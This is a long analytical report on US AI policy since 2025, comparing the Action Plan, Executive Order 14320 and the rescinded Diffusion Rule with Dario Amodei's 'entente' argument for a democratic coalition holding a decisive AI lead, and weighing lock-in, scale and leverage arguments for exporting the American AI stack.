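# The "win the AI race" doctrine in US policy since 2025 and the export of the American AI stack

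## The idea of a democratic coalition with a decisive AI lead

Since January 2025 the United States government has treated leadership in artificial intelligence as a national goal, which officials usually describe as winning a race against China. The AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320, both from July 2025, shaped the policy. The order set up a program to promote complete American AI systems abroad. Companies have made similar offers of their own to governments, such as OpenAI for Countries.

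Advocates of an older argument, the coalition-lead logic, also want the United States ahead in AI, but as part of a group of democracies that gains a decisive lead together, keeps the necessary hardware from its rivals, and shares the benefits with states that support it. This logic is easy to confuse with Washington's policy because the two share much of their vocabulary and some of their instruments. Does US policy since 2025 build a coalition's lead, or something else, such as a large export business or a lead for the United States alone?

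### The stack and its scarce layer

People in the field describe AI as a "stack" of layers, each depending on the one below. Specialized chips do the calculations. Data centers house the chips and supply their computing power, or "compute". Developers use compute and very large amounts of data to train models, and other firms build applications on the models. The full AI stack is everything needed to run AI, including these layers and security.

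Definitions of the AI stack vary. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, named chips, models and applications in an interview described in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026) counts eight layers, starting with raw materials and energy, where China dominates and leads respectively, and ending with devices and digital services. Rhodium argues that Washington's shorter list makes the United States look stronger than it is because it includes mostly the layers where America is strong.

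A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The leading American ones are mostly closed, which means the developer keeps the trained parameters, or "weights", on servers it controls and sells access, which it can withdraw. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and Chinese labs have released many of the best. Rhodium Group finds that buyers like these models because they are cheap and nobody can revoke access. *2028* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, points out that anyone can also strip out the safeguards. Open weights are also a problem for a coalition, because once a developer has published them, no government can deny them to a rival or hold them back as a reward for friends.

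Advanced chips are easier to withhold because very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips that American AI runs on, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. By Rhodium Group's count, TSMC's capacity for processes finer than 7 nanometers is more than 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and SMIC, the Chinese companies closest to competing. AI chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Three companies control that market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, with about 85% between them, and Micron of the United States. Under Rhodium's most generous assumptions, Huawei could have enough processors for about 6 million AI chips in 2027, roughly as many as Nvidia shipped of one chip generation in the year to autumn 2025, but a memory shortage could keep the number of finished chips well below that.

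Rhodium finds that electricity supply limits new data centers outside China, while China has power to spare. A strategy of denial has to target whatever the rival lacks, which in China's case is chips.

Governments deny access to chips through export licences, which give permission to send a controlled item to a given country or user. US export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese developer can rent the same hardware in a Southeast Asian data center, as Anthropic complains. The US also can't restrict supply alone, because the factories are in Taiwan, most of the memory comes from South Korea, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply much of the equipment. There is therefore a practical case for a coalition, apart from any argument about democracy.

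### The entente argument

The best-known version of the argument for a democratic coalition with a decisive AI lead is the "entente strategy", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the name from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American policy research organization.

He thinks AI should cure diseases and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor democracy or peace. If anything, he thinks it helps autocrats by improving their propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, his term for systems that amount to a country of geniuses in a data center.

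In Amodei's strategy, democracies would form a coalition to seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in AI. They would protect the supply of hardware they depend on, build larger AI systems fast, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries for as long as they could. The coalition would use this advantage to become militarily superior, while offering the benefits of powerful AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the US program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As the group grew, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up competition with the democracies in return for the benefits. He hopes the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they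 held when the Soviet Union fell.

Some of the wording is more modest than the strategy's reputation. Amodei writes of a "clear" advantage, which may be temporary, and says only that democracies "may be able to" turn it into a durable one. The condition for joining is also political, since a country must support a democratic strategy. The passage does not mention exports or market share, and nothing in it suggests that buying American products could substitute for that support.

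Others were making similar arguments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in July 2024 that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one, according to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026). In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) called on the United States to work with allies to secure democratic advantage at the frontier. These arguments are not fully independent, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, two of that paper's four authors, are among the people Amodei thanks for comments on his latest policy essay.

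Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contains the most detailed version of the idea. He wants coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards for civil liberties. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. He also criticizes treating AI as trade policy, with the aim to "diffuse our technology stack around the world". This is in slight tension with Anthropic's own May 2026 paper, in which the company asked the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI. The two positions are compatible if exports support the coalition's lead and never go to its rival, which seems to be what the company means.

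Within days of the 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West scales quickly, China will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, he argues, nobody knows how to control an AI that matches people at essentially every cognitive task, so whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. He proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, allow every AI tool that meets them, and hold back human-level general AI until its makers can show that they can control it.

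Amodei conceded part of this in January 2026, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. But he thinks a general halt is hopeless, because authoritarian countries would carry on and no one could enforce a deal. He would instead deny them chips to slow them down by a few years, and let the democracies "spend" that buffer on more careful development. Tegmark is content to wait another couple of decades for general AI. So they disagree about whether China would race regardless and whether a few years would be long enough to learn how to control these systems, and neither can show that he is right about the second point.

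Another doubt is whether a lead in hardware produces an equally large lead in models, which it has not done so far. Rhodium Group reports that American firms outspent Chinese ones on data centers by five to one in 2022 and 2023 and by ten to one in 2025. Chinese labs still narrowed the gap in model quality by finding better algorithms, getting round the export controls, and training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic takes this as a reason to close the loopholes. It argues, and may well be right, that better algorithms increase what compute can do but don't replace it.

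### Three meanings of "winning"

When American officials speak of winning, they may mean that an American company has the most capable model, a lead that can change with every release. In July 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, warned that the country was in danger of losing the race. A Chinese model had just taken first place on a public leaderboard for web programming, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

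They may instead mean market share. "The metric is market share," Krishnan said in 2025, in the conversation that Axios described. Sacks said in Pittsburgh that if American companies have 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. On another occasion, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, he spoke of 80% of global compute. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, which gives different answers. For example, a Chinese open-weight model running on Nvidia chips in Brazil is an American success if one counts compute, but a Chinese success if one counts tokens by model.

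The remaining meaning is a lead too large for anyone to overtake. Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader pulls further ahead. Sacks has played this down. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he was pleased in August 2025 that five American companies were competing closely and no single model dominated, though he added that this could change. An analyst writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that such an advantage would last unless it were immediately decisive, since Chinese labs would be close behind. Even Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

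CIO Dive reports that Sacks says winning requires out-innovating the competition, building the most infrastructure and having the biggest ecosystem. This list combines different meanings of winning, which can conflict. Selling chips to China raises the American share of the chip market but may also improve Chinese models, which is why Amodei calls such sales self-defeating. Krishnan responds that the sales take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. The argument for a coalition lead requires a lead in capability, and market share matters to it only as a means to that lead.

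### Five tests

The five tests below are this report's own. They are based on Amodei's essays, but he does not set them out as a list.

| Test | Question | Would count for | Would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Does policy keep the rival behind? | Washington refuses licences for advanced chips bound for China | Washington grants them |
| Membership | Do states get in because they are democracies? | Entry terms cover elections, civil liberties or AI surveillance | An autocracy gets in on its money or energy, with no such terms |
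| Sharing | Do members get the best technology? | Partners get the newest chips and models when American customers do | Partners get older versions, or lose access without notice |
| Exchange | Do members give support in return for benefits? | An agreement ties access to a political or security commitment | Any approved buyer gets the package and owes only the price |
| Use | Is there a plan for using the lead, including time for safety? | The government sets aside part of the lead for safety work | Officials cite the race as grounds for less of it |

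The lead test is the easiest to apply, because licences are discrete decisions. In January 2026 Washington moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, which counts against US policy on this test. Amodei called the idea "crazy", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). It is harder to judge how much such sales shrink the lead.

The 2024 essay puts democracies at the core of the coalition but extends its benefits to "a wider and wider group" of countries, and the 2026 version also admits less natural partners that meet the standards. Having an autocratic customer therefore doesn't prove that the strategy has failed, since that depends on the terms of the deal. Placing large data centers in non-democratic countries is more delicate than selling to them. Amodei lists countries that host such centers among his worries because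 their governments could seize the machines and the AI running on them.

Amodei's two essays set different standards for sharing. In 2024 he promised the benefits of AI, which might mean medicines and economic growth, and only in 2026 did he ask members to share the chips. Partners have reason to care about the difference because, as the Austrian international affairs institute oiip argues, hardly any state can build the whole stack for itself. Access is therefore a strong incentive, but partners also worry about losing it.

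An ordinary sale fails the exchange test on either of its two readings. The strict reading requires support for a strategy that promotes democracy. The loose reading also accepts a promise to enforce American chip controls, because this helps keep the rival behind.

The use test draws more on the later essays than on the first. In 2024 Amodei wanted the lead for military strength, for setting the terms on which AI enters the world, and for countering autocracies' propaganda. Time for safety became a reason only in January 2026, with the idea of a buffer. Suppose Chinese labs trail by *L* months and extra care delays American labs by *S* months. If the Chinese labs do not slow down as well, the lead falls to *L* − *S*, and the democracies stay ahead only while *S* is smaller than *L*. In May 2026 Anthropic put the gap at several months or more, which leaves little time for extra care.

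One episode that same month is an example of evidence against this idea. President Trump was due to sign an order establishing a 90-day government review of new frontier models. Buntz reports that he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued by phone that the review would slow American labs in their competition with China. The order he signed on June 2 asks developers to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release.

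## What the official texts say

The first of these texts is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Until then, the United States had required export licences for advanced AI chips mainly for China, Russia and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence for exports to every country, with exemptions for some.

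### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier was China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, and Commerce would refuse nearly all applications to export chips to them. More than 100 countries fell in between, each with a cap on its chip imports.

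Commerce capped each middle-tier country's chip imports from 2025 through 2027 at 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count toward it.

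The rule allowed two main ways around the ceiling. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. Large cloud companies from the top tier could also apply for a standing approval to build data centers abroad, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time, but exempted open weights.

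This design resembles the coalition-lead logic quite closely. A core group shares chips freely, the rival gets none, and countries in between get more if they help enforce the controls. The 18 allies in the top tier are also all democracies, but Commerce left most of the world's democracies out of that tier. India, Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal were in the middle tier, alongside Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Commerce gave more weight to whether a country could keep chips from leaking to China than to how that country chose its government.

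### Dominance becomes the goal

On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also had them review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend or withdraw whatever hindered the new policy. The order is short and does not mention allies, China or democracy.

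Vice President JD Vance introduced the policy to foreign governments on February 11, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told them that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He warned them against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, which he said would chain them to "an authoritarian master", and promised to work with allies to keep adversaries from getting advanced AI.

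Vance distinguished between suppliers on political grounds, warning governments about buying from authoritarian states, but he set no political condition for buying from America. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The department objected to the paperwork and to the diplomatic damage from downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, promised an inclusive strategy that would bring American AI to trusted foreign countries while keeping it from adversaries.

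On the same day, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, and cautioned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The administration removed the ceilings for middle-tier countries but kept the barrier against China, at least on paper. It did not say how it would decide which countries were "trusted".

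### Pillar III of the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered, on July 23, 2025. Three officials signed it: his science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They open by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which they say "the United States and its allies" must win as America won the space race. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

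That argument is about the size of a country's AI ecosystem, which can be the largest without having the best model, and Sacks has defined winning by market share. But the plan also says that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, so it contains at least two of the meanings of winning.

The first two of the plan's three pillars cover domestic innovation and infrastructure. Pillar III, on diplomacy and security, takes up four of the plan's 23 pages. It starts from the claim that America already leads in data center construction, computing hardware and models. Under the plan, the country should turn this advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment.

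Amodei's entente has a core of democracies that builds the lead and an outer circle that shares the benefits. In Pillar III the United States already has the lead, and the alliance consists of countries that adopt its technology. These countries roughly match the outer circle, but Pillar III has no core that builds and decides together. The plan does depend on other countries in one area, chipmaking, where the three officials acknowledge that "America and its close allies" hold near-monopolies on many critical parts of the process.

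**Exports.** The pillar's first recommendation is to offer the full AI stack, along with American standards, to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance". The AI Action Plan argues that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them. It asks the Commerce Department to collect proposals for complete packages from groups of companies, and several agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the State Department, to help close the deals. It does not define the alliance, list its members or explain what joining would involve.

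**International bodies.** The next section, on countering Chinese influence, is the only one in the plan that mentions "like-minded nations" and "shared values". Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio complain that too many efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and similar bodies have produced burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They want American diplomats to promote approaches that favor innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence" instead. Their complaint about surveillance standards is close to Amodei's worry. But the G7's members are rich democracies, so a government that wanted to build a democratic coalition might have started there.

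**Export controls.** Three sections deal with denying technology to adversaries. The officials want to use location checks to make sure advanced chips are not in countries of concern, and to monitor more closely the places where smugglers might divert them. They also want to control the components of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict the major machines but leave many sub-systems uncontrolled, so a Chinese firm that can't buy a machine may still be able to buy its parts.

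American controls work poorly if another country "backfills", meaning that its firms sell China what American firms may not. The plan therefore recommends asking allies to adopt the American controls and punishing them if they don't. Its tools include the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which penalize a country for its trade with a third country. A separate recommendation calls for a diplomatic plan for "an AI global alliance" that would "induce key allies" to adopt matching controls. It also favors agreements among small groups of countries over treaty bodies that include everyone.

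These passages are the closest the plan comes to describing a coalition, since they require several countries to act together to keep a rival behind. They are also its bluntest toward allies, who are supposed to adopt controls written in Washington, although the same section directs officials to "develop new controls" jointly with them.

**Risk.** The last two sections of Pillar III cover testing frontier models for national security risks and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. The section on testing says that because America leads, the risks in its models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, a lead gives a country early warning of dangers. This is close to Amodei's later idea of a buffer, but the plan uses the time to prepare for adversaries' models and never suggests slowing American ones.

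Pillar III is also in some tension with the first pillar, where the officials call for leading American open-weight models and say these have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Promoting open weights makes sense if the aim is adoption but fits less well with denial, since the weights reach China too.

### Executive Order 14320 and its purpose

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed the order that put its export recommendation into effect. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025) begins with a statement that the United States must lead in developing general-purpose and frontier AI and ensure that the world adopts American AI technologies, standards and "governance models". Adoption is supposed to "strengthen relationships with our allies and secure our continued technological dominance". Trump does not explain how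 adoption would secure this dominance.

The policy clause that follows is narrower. It commits the United States to preserving and extending its leadership and to reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", by supporting the deployment of American AI around the world. A government could reduce this dependence without affecting the rival's capabilities. If a ministry in Kenya replaces a Chinese model with an American one, dependence on China falls and the Chinese lab may lose some revenue, but its next model is no worse.

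Most of the order is about how to sell American AI abroad. Trump told the Commerce Department to create the AI exports program within 90 days and invite proposals from industry-led consortia, and left the working rules to the department. A package has to include hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Selected packages get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

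Companies must "identify specific target countries or regional blocs" in their proposals. The Commerce Department then chooses among the proposals, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office. Officials can therefore reject a target, but the companies draw up the first list of possible coalition members. Proposals must comply with American export controls and rules on end users, which excludes some buyers, but the order sets no requirements for how a buyer is governed.

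Second, the order does describe something partner countries might contribute. The secretary of state is to help them create regulations, data rules and infrastructure "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems", and to analyze regulations and technical barriers that make American offers less competitive. A partner would thus contribute by opening its market, a form of support that any exporter wants from its customers.

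### Marking the two texts

The table below applies the five tests to the paragraph on exports in Pillar III and the purpose clause of Executive Order 14320. The marks cover only the aims in these two passages.

| Test | Pillar III, exports paragraph | Executive Order 14320, purpose clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Partial: it aims to win customers from rivals, not to slow their AI | Pass: it calls for frontier leadership and continued dominance |
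| Membership | Fail: any country "willing to join" may do so | Fail: it wants adoption "worldwide" and names no condition |
| Sharing | Partial: it offers every layer, but not necessarily the newest products | Partial: it promotes full packages, again with no promise about quality |
| Exchange | Unclear: joining an alliance suggests duties, but it lists none | Fail: better relations are a hoped-for result of the sale |
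| Use | Fail: it gives no purpose for the lead beyond keeping allies off rival technology | Fail: dominance is the purpose |

A paragraph about exports may be too narrow to meet some of these tests, and reading it with the rest of Pillar III raises two of the marks. The sections on export controls add the missing denial of technology to the rival, which turns the partial mark on the lead into a pass. They also state that Washington wants matching controls from allies, which satisfies the looser reading of the exchange test. But the plan does not make access to the stack conditional on those controls. It threatens uncooperative allies with tariffs and export law, whereas Amodei's strategy relies on the benefits to attract them.

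The rest of the plan helps less with the use test. In the first pillar, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio admit that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommend research into interpreting and controlling them. They justify this research largely by its value for defense and other high-stakes uses, and they do not propose using any part of the lead for it. Nothing elsewhere in the plan limits the alliance to democracies or asks members to respect civil liberties, so the plan's mark for membership stays the same.

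The vocabulary of the two documents suggests the same conclusion. The counts below leave out the plan's table of contents, uses of "partners" that don't refer to countries, and the name of the National Energy Dominance Council.

| Word | Action Plan | Executive Order 14320 |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, allies | 12 | 1 |
| Partners, partner countries | 3 | 1 |
| Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| Adversary, adversaries | 14 | 1 |
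| Dominance | 6 | 1 |
| Democracy, democratic | 0 | 0 |

The plan mentions allies often, but gives them a fairly narrow role. Six of the 12 mentions are in passages about export controls, and three describe allies as users of American technology. The others refer to allies as fellow winners of the race, as manufacturers and as partners in biosecurity.

The zero counts are harder to interpret, because a writer can describe a democratic alliance without using the word. The plan also contains "authoritarian influence" once and "American values" four times, and Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio care about free speech, though mainly in the models that Americans use. Still, in the paragraph on who may join the alliance, they require only willingness. They would probably have mentioned a country's political system there if they had wanted it to affect access to American AI.

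### From the National Security Strategy to "Super Intelligence"

Trump kept the language of dominance in later orders. In November 2025 he wrote in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order on AI for science, that America was in "a race for global technology dominance". A month later, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order against state AI laws, he wrote that leadership in AI would promote "dominance across many domains". By then he was using the race to argue about domestic regulation as much as foreign policy.

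The National Security Strategy, which the White House published in December 2025, says it is a core US interest that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, "drive the world forward". It also says the United States seeks good commercial relations with other nations "without imposing on them democratic or other social change" that differs widely from their traditions. It rejects lecturing the Gulf monarchies about their form of government.

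This goes further than the Action Plan's silence, because the administration had now ruled out, as a general principle, the kind of bargain over democracy that the coalition-lead logic proposes. The administration is less consistent about Europe, where the strategy calls on American diplomats to stand up for "genuine democracy" and free expression. Those demands are directed at some of America's oldest democratic allies and are unrelated to chip access.

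The strategy does better than the earlier texts on the looser version of the exchange test because it offers technology as a reward for helping to contain the rival. Countries that take more responsibility for security in their own regions and align their export controls with America's could receive more favorable treatment in trade, technology sharing and defense procurement. The strategy says this treatment is only "potentially" available, but it is still a real exchange, and a government of any type could accept it.

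Trump signed the most recent text, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, on September 29, 2026 (White House, 2026). According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in new correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old terms. The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program that fall.

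Mills (2026) reports in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. In the meantime, Wiley explains, "super intelligence" includes everything under the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition would cover a spam filter. Researchers and AI companies normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

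The change makes the goal less clear. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of the government's site SI.gov, says that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it. Under the order's definition, this is a race to make and sell software that already exists. The term ordinarily means a machine more capable than any person, and a small lead in a race to build one might prove decisive.

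The rest of the page suggests that the policy is the same. It repeats the Action Plan's claim about the largest ecosystem almost unchanged, replacing "AI" with "SI" and "military" with "security", and describes Executive Order 14320 as exporting the American stack to "allies and partners around the world". Six days before the renaming, Kratsios had made familiar points at the United Nations Security Council, where, according to Wiley, he argued against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, and promoted American technology.

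On the day of the signing, the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on AI safety. It commits their companies to internal controls on frontier models, outside assessments of those controls, and board oversight of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mills notes that the accord has no legal force. It goes beyond the Action Plan's requests to companies, but it does not commit the US to using any of its lead to make AI safe.

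Trump seems aware of the other meaning of his new term. On December 4, he said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added that some care was necessary, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. She found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

### What changed after Biden

The largest change was in how Washington treats countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. Under the Diffusion Rule, such a country started with a numerical limit and had to negotiate for a higher one. Under the Action Plan and Executive Order 14320, it is a potential customer, and American officials are supposed to help with the sale and its financing. The tiers, the numerical limits and the published list of 18 favored allies are gone. As a result, India is no longer formally ranked below those allies, and Japan has no written guarantee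 of better treatment than Saudi Arabia.

The stated purpose also changed. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum called for leadership in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and for a system of international governance that, among other things, realized democratic values. Trump's texts call for dominance instead and present most international governance as a threat to innovation. This changes the membership test mainly in wording, because Biden's chip rule did not sort countries by democracy either.

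Much of Biden's policy carried over. Both administrations wanted the United States to lead, sought to keep advanced chips from China, and pressed allies to match American controls. The Action Plan threatens uncooperative allies with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which was already one of Biden's main instruments against Chinese chipmaking. The Biden White House also wanted to spread American technology before the export program existed. When it announced the Diffusion Rule, it said it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". The two administrations disagreed over whether to achieve this by rationing chips or by promoting them.

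These documents all have less legal force than their tone suggests. The Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation, but the government dropped it before anyone had to comply. The Action Plan is mostly a list of "recommended policy actions", and a speech or a national strategy does not oblige anyone to issue or refuse a licence. Executive Order 14320 does bind federal agencies, but only within existing law and subject to available funds. It also states that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a partner government could not use it to demand the chips or models it had been led to expect.

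The texts also do not rank their aims, which matters most when two of them conflict. When Washington moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, supporters could have quoted the Action Plan on meeting global demand so that buyers do not turn to America's rivals, while opponents could have quoted the next page, on denying adversaries advanced computing power.

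## The theory: why selling the stack might secure a lead, and why it might not

Trump's advisers and supporters give three reasons why worldwide adoption of American AI could secure US dominance. Foreign buyers may find American technology hard to replace once they have built on it, their purchases may fund better chips and models, and their dependence may give the US government influence over them. None of these mechanisms is specific to AI, so there is plenty of older theory to check them against.

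### Lock-in

Sacks takes his argument from the technology business, where he made his career. "Diffusion, again, is how technology companies win," he said in remarks that MeriTalk reported. He wants American technology to become the standard that others build on, so he would count an 80% market share as winning.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The paper's main example is CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. Developers write tools for CUDA because it has the most users, and the tools attract more users. Anyone who moves to another company's chips has to adapt and retest their code. Even free software can strengthen this loop. PyTorch, the most popular programming library for machine learning, usually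 runs on CUDA and so brings customers to Nvidia.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* why such positions tend to last. Newcomers join the network that already has the most members, and even with a better product, a challenger must persuade many users to move at about the same time.

The institute's historical example is the contest between two mobile phone standards, Europe's GSM and America's CDMA. GSM had more than 90% of the market by 2014, although CDMA was technically better. That supports the claim about lock-in, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a lead in capability. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could have the largest market share with the second-best models.

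Lock-in is also much weaker in some layers of the stack than in others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, ten equal firms score 1,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Frontier-model usage scores only about 1,150 and cloud platforms 1,410, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the machines that print the finest chips score 10,000. The index measures concentration among firms rather than countries, so it understates American companies' combined share of the cloud market. But a customer who can choose among a dozen model providers can probably also choose a Chinese one. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, made its programming interface compatible with OpenAI's so that developers can switch by changing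 a few lines of code.

CUDA is therefore the strongest example of how American technology can lock in customers, and AI models are a weak one. Chip packaging and lithography are even tighter bottlenecks, but their main suppliers are TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

### Scale

Designing a chip or training a model costs roughly the same however many customers there are, so a company with more customers can spend more on the next generation. American chip companies depend heavily on foreign buyers. According to the America First Policy Institute, they hold about half of the world semiconductor market and make around three-quarters of their sales abroad, while the US accounts for about a fifth of world demand.

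Whether foreign sales help secure the American lead depends partly on who is buying. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger 2026) models two rival powers that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. Each has an upstream industry, such as chips, and a downstream industry, such as AI, whose unit costs fall as its output grows. The paper's main example is the sale of American chips to China, which earns a profit and may help American chipmakers grow. But Chinese firms use the chips to make AI products that compete with American ones worldwide. The sale also gives other countries a better alternative if Washington cuts them off.

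Clayton and colleagues find that a power gains from restricting such sales when the two sides' downstream products are close substitutes, but does better to trade freely and take the profit when the products serve different purposes. American and Chinese models serve much the same purposes, which suggests that restriction is the better policy for AI. However, the result comes from a model of economic power and profit that does not include a race toward a decisive technology.

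Selling to third countries brings in revenue without supplying the rival directly, but it may still supply the rival indirectly. The America First Policy Institute, which favors exports, reports that the Chinese company ByteDance has legally used a data center in Malaysia with 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The evidence that foreign revenue drives innovation is mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites analysts who warn that export controls reduce the revenue American chip companies spend on research, but also a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. A foreign sale also adds much less revenue when a chipmaker can already sell everything it makes, because the foreign buyer mostly replaces an American one and the chipmaker gains only whatever the foreign buyer pays above the American price.

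### Leverage

A government can also use other countries' dependence to influence them, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence. They observe that networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States and its allies have used it in both ways.

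The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies at the hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that Washington could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off. Export controls give it that power for AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Buyers can anticipate a seller's leverage and try to escape it. Farrell and Newman expect states that fear being cut off to insulate themselves or build alternatives, and they expect more of this the more a powerful state exploits its position. They give the example of China, which reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. They think the greater danger to American power comes from allies, who are better placed to build working alternatives.

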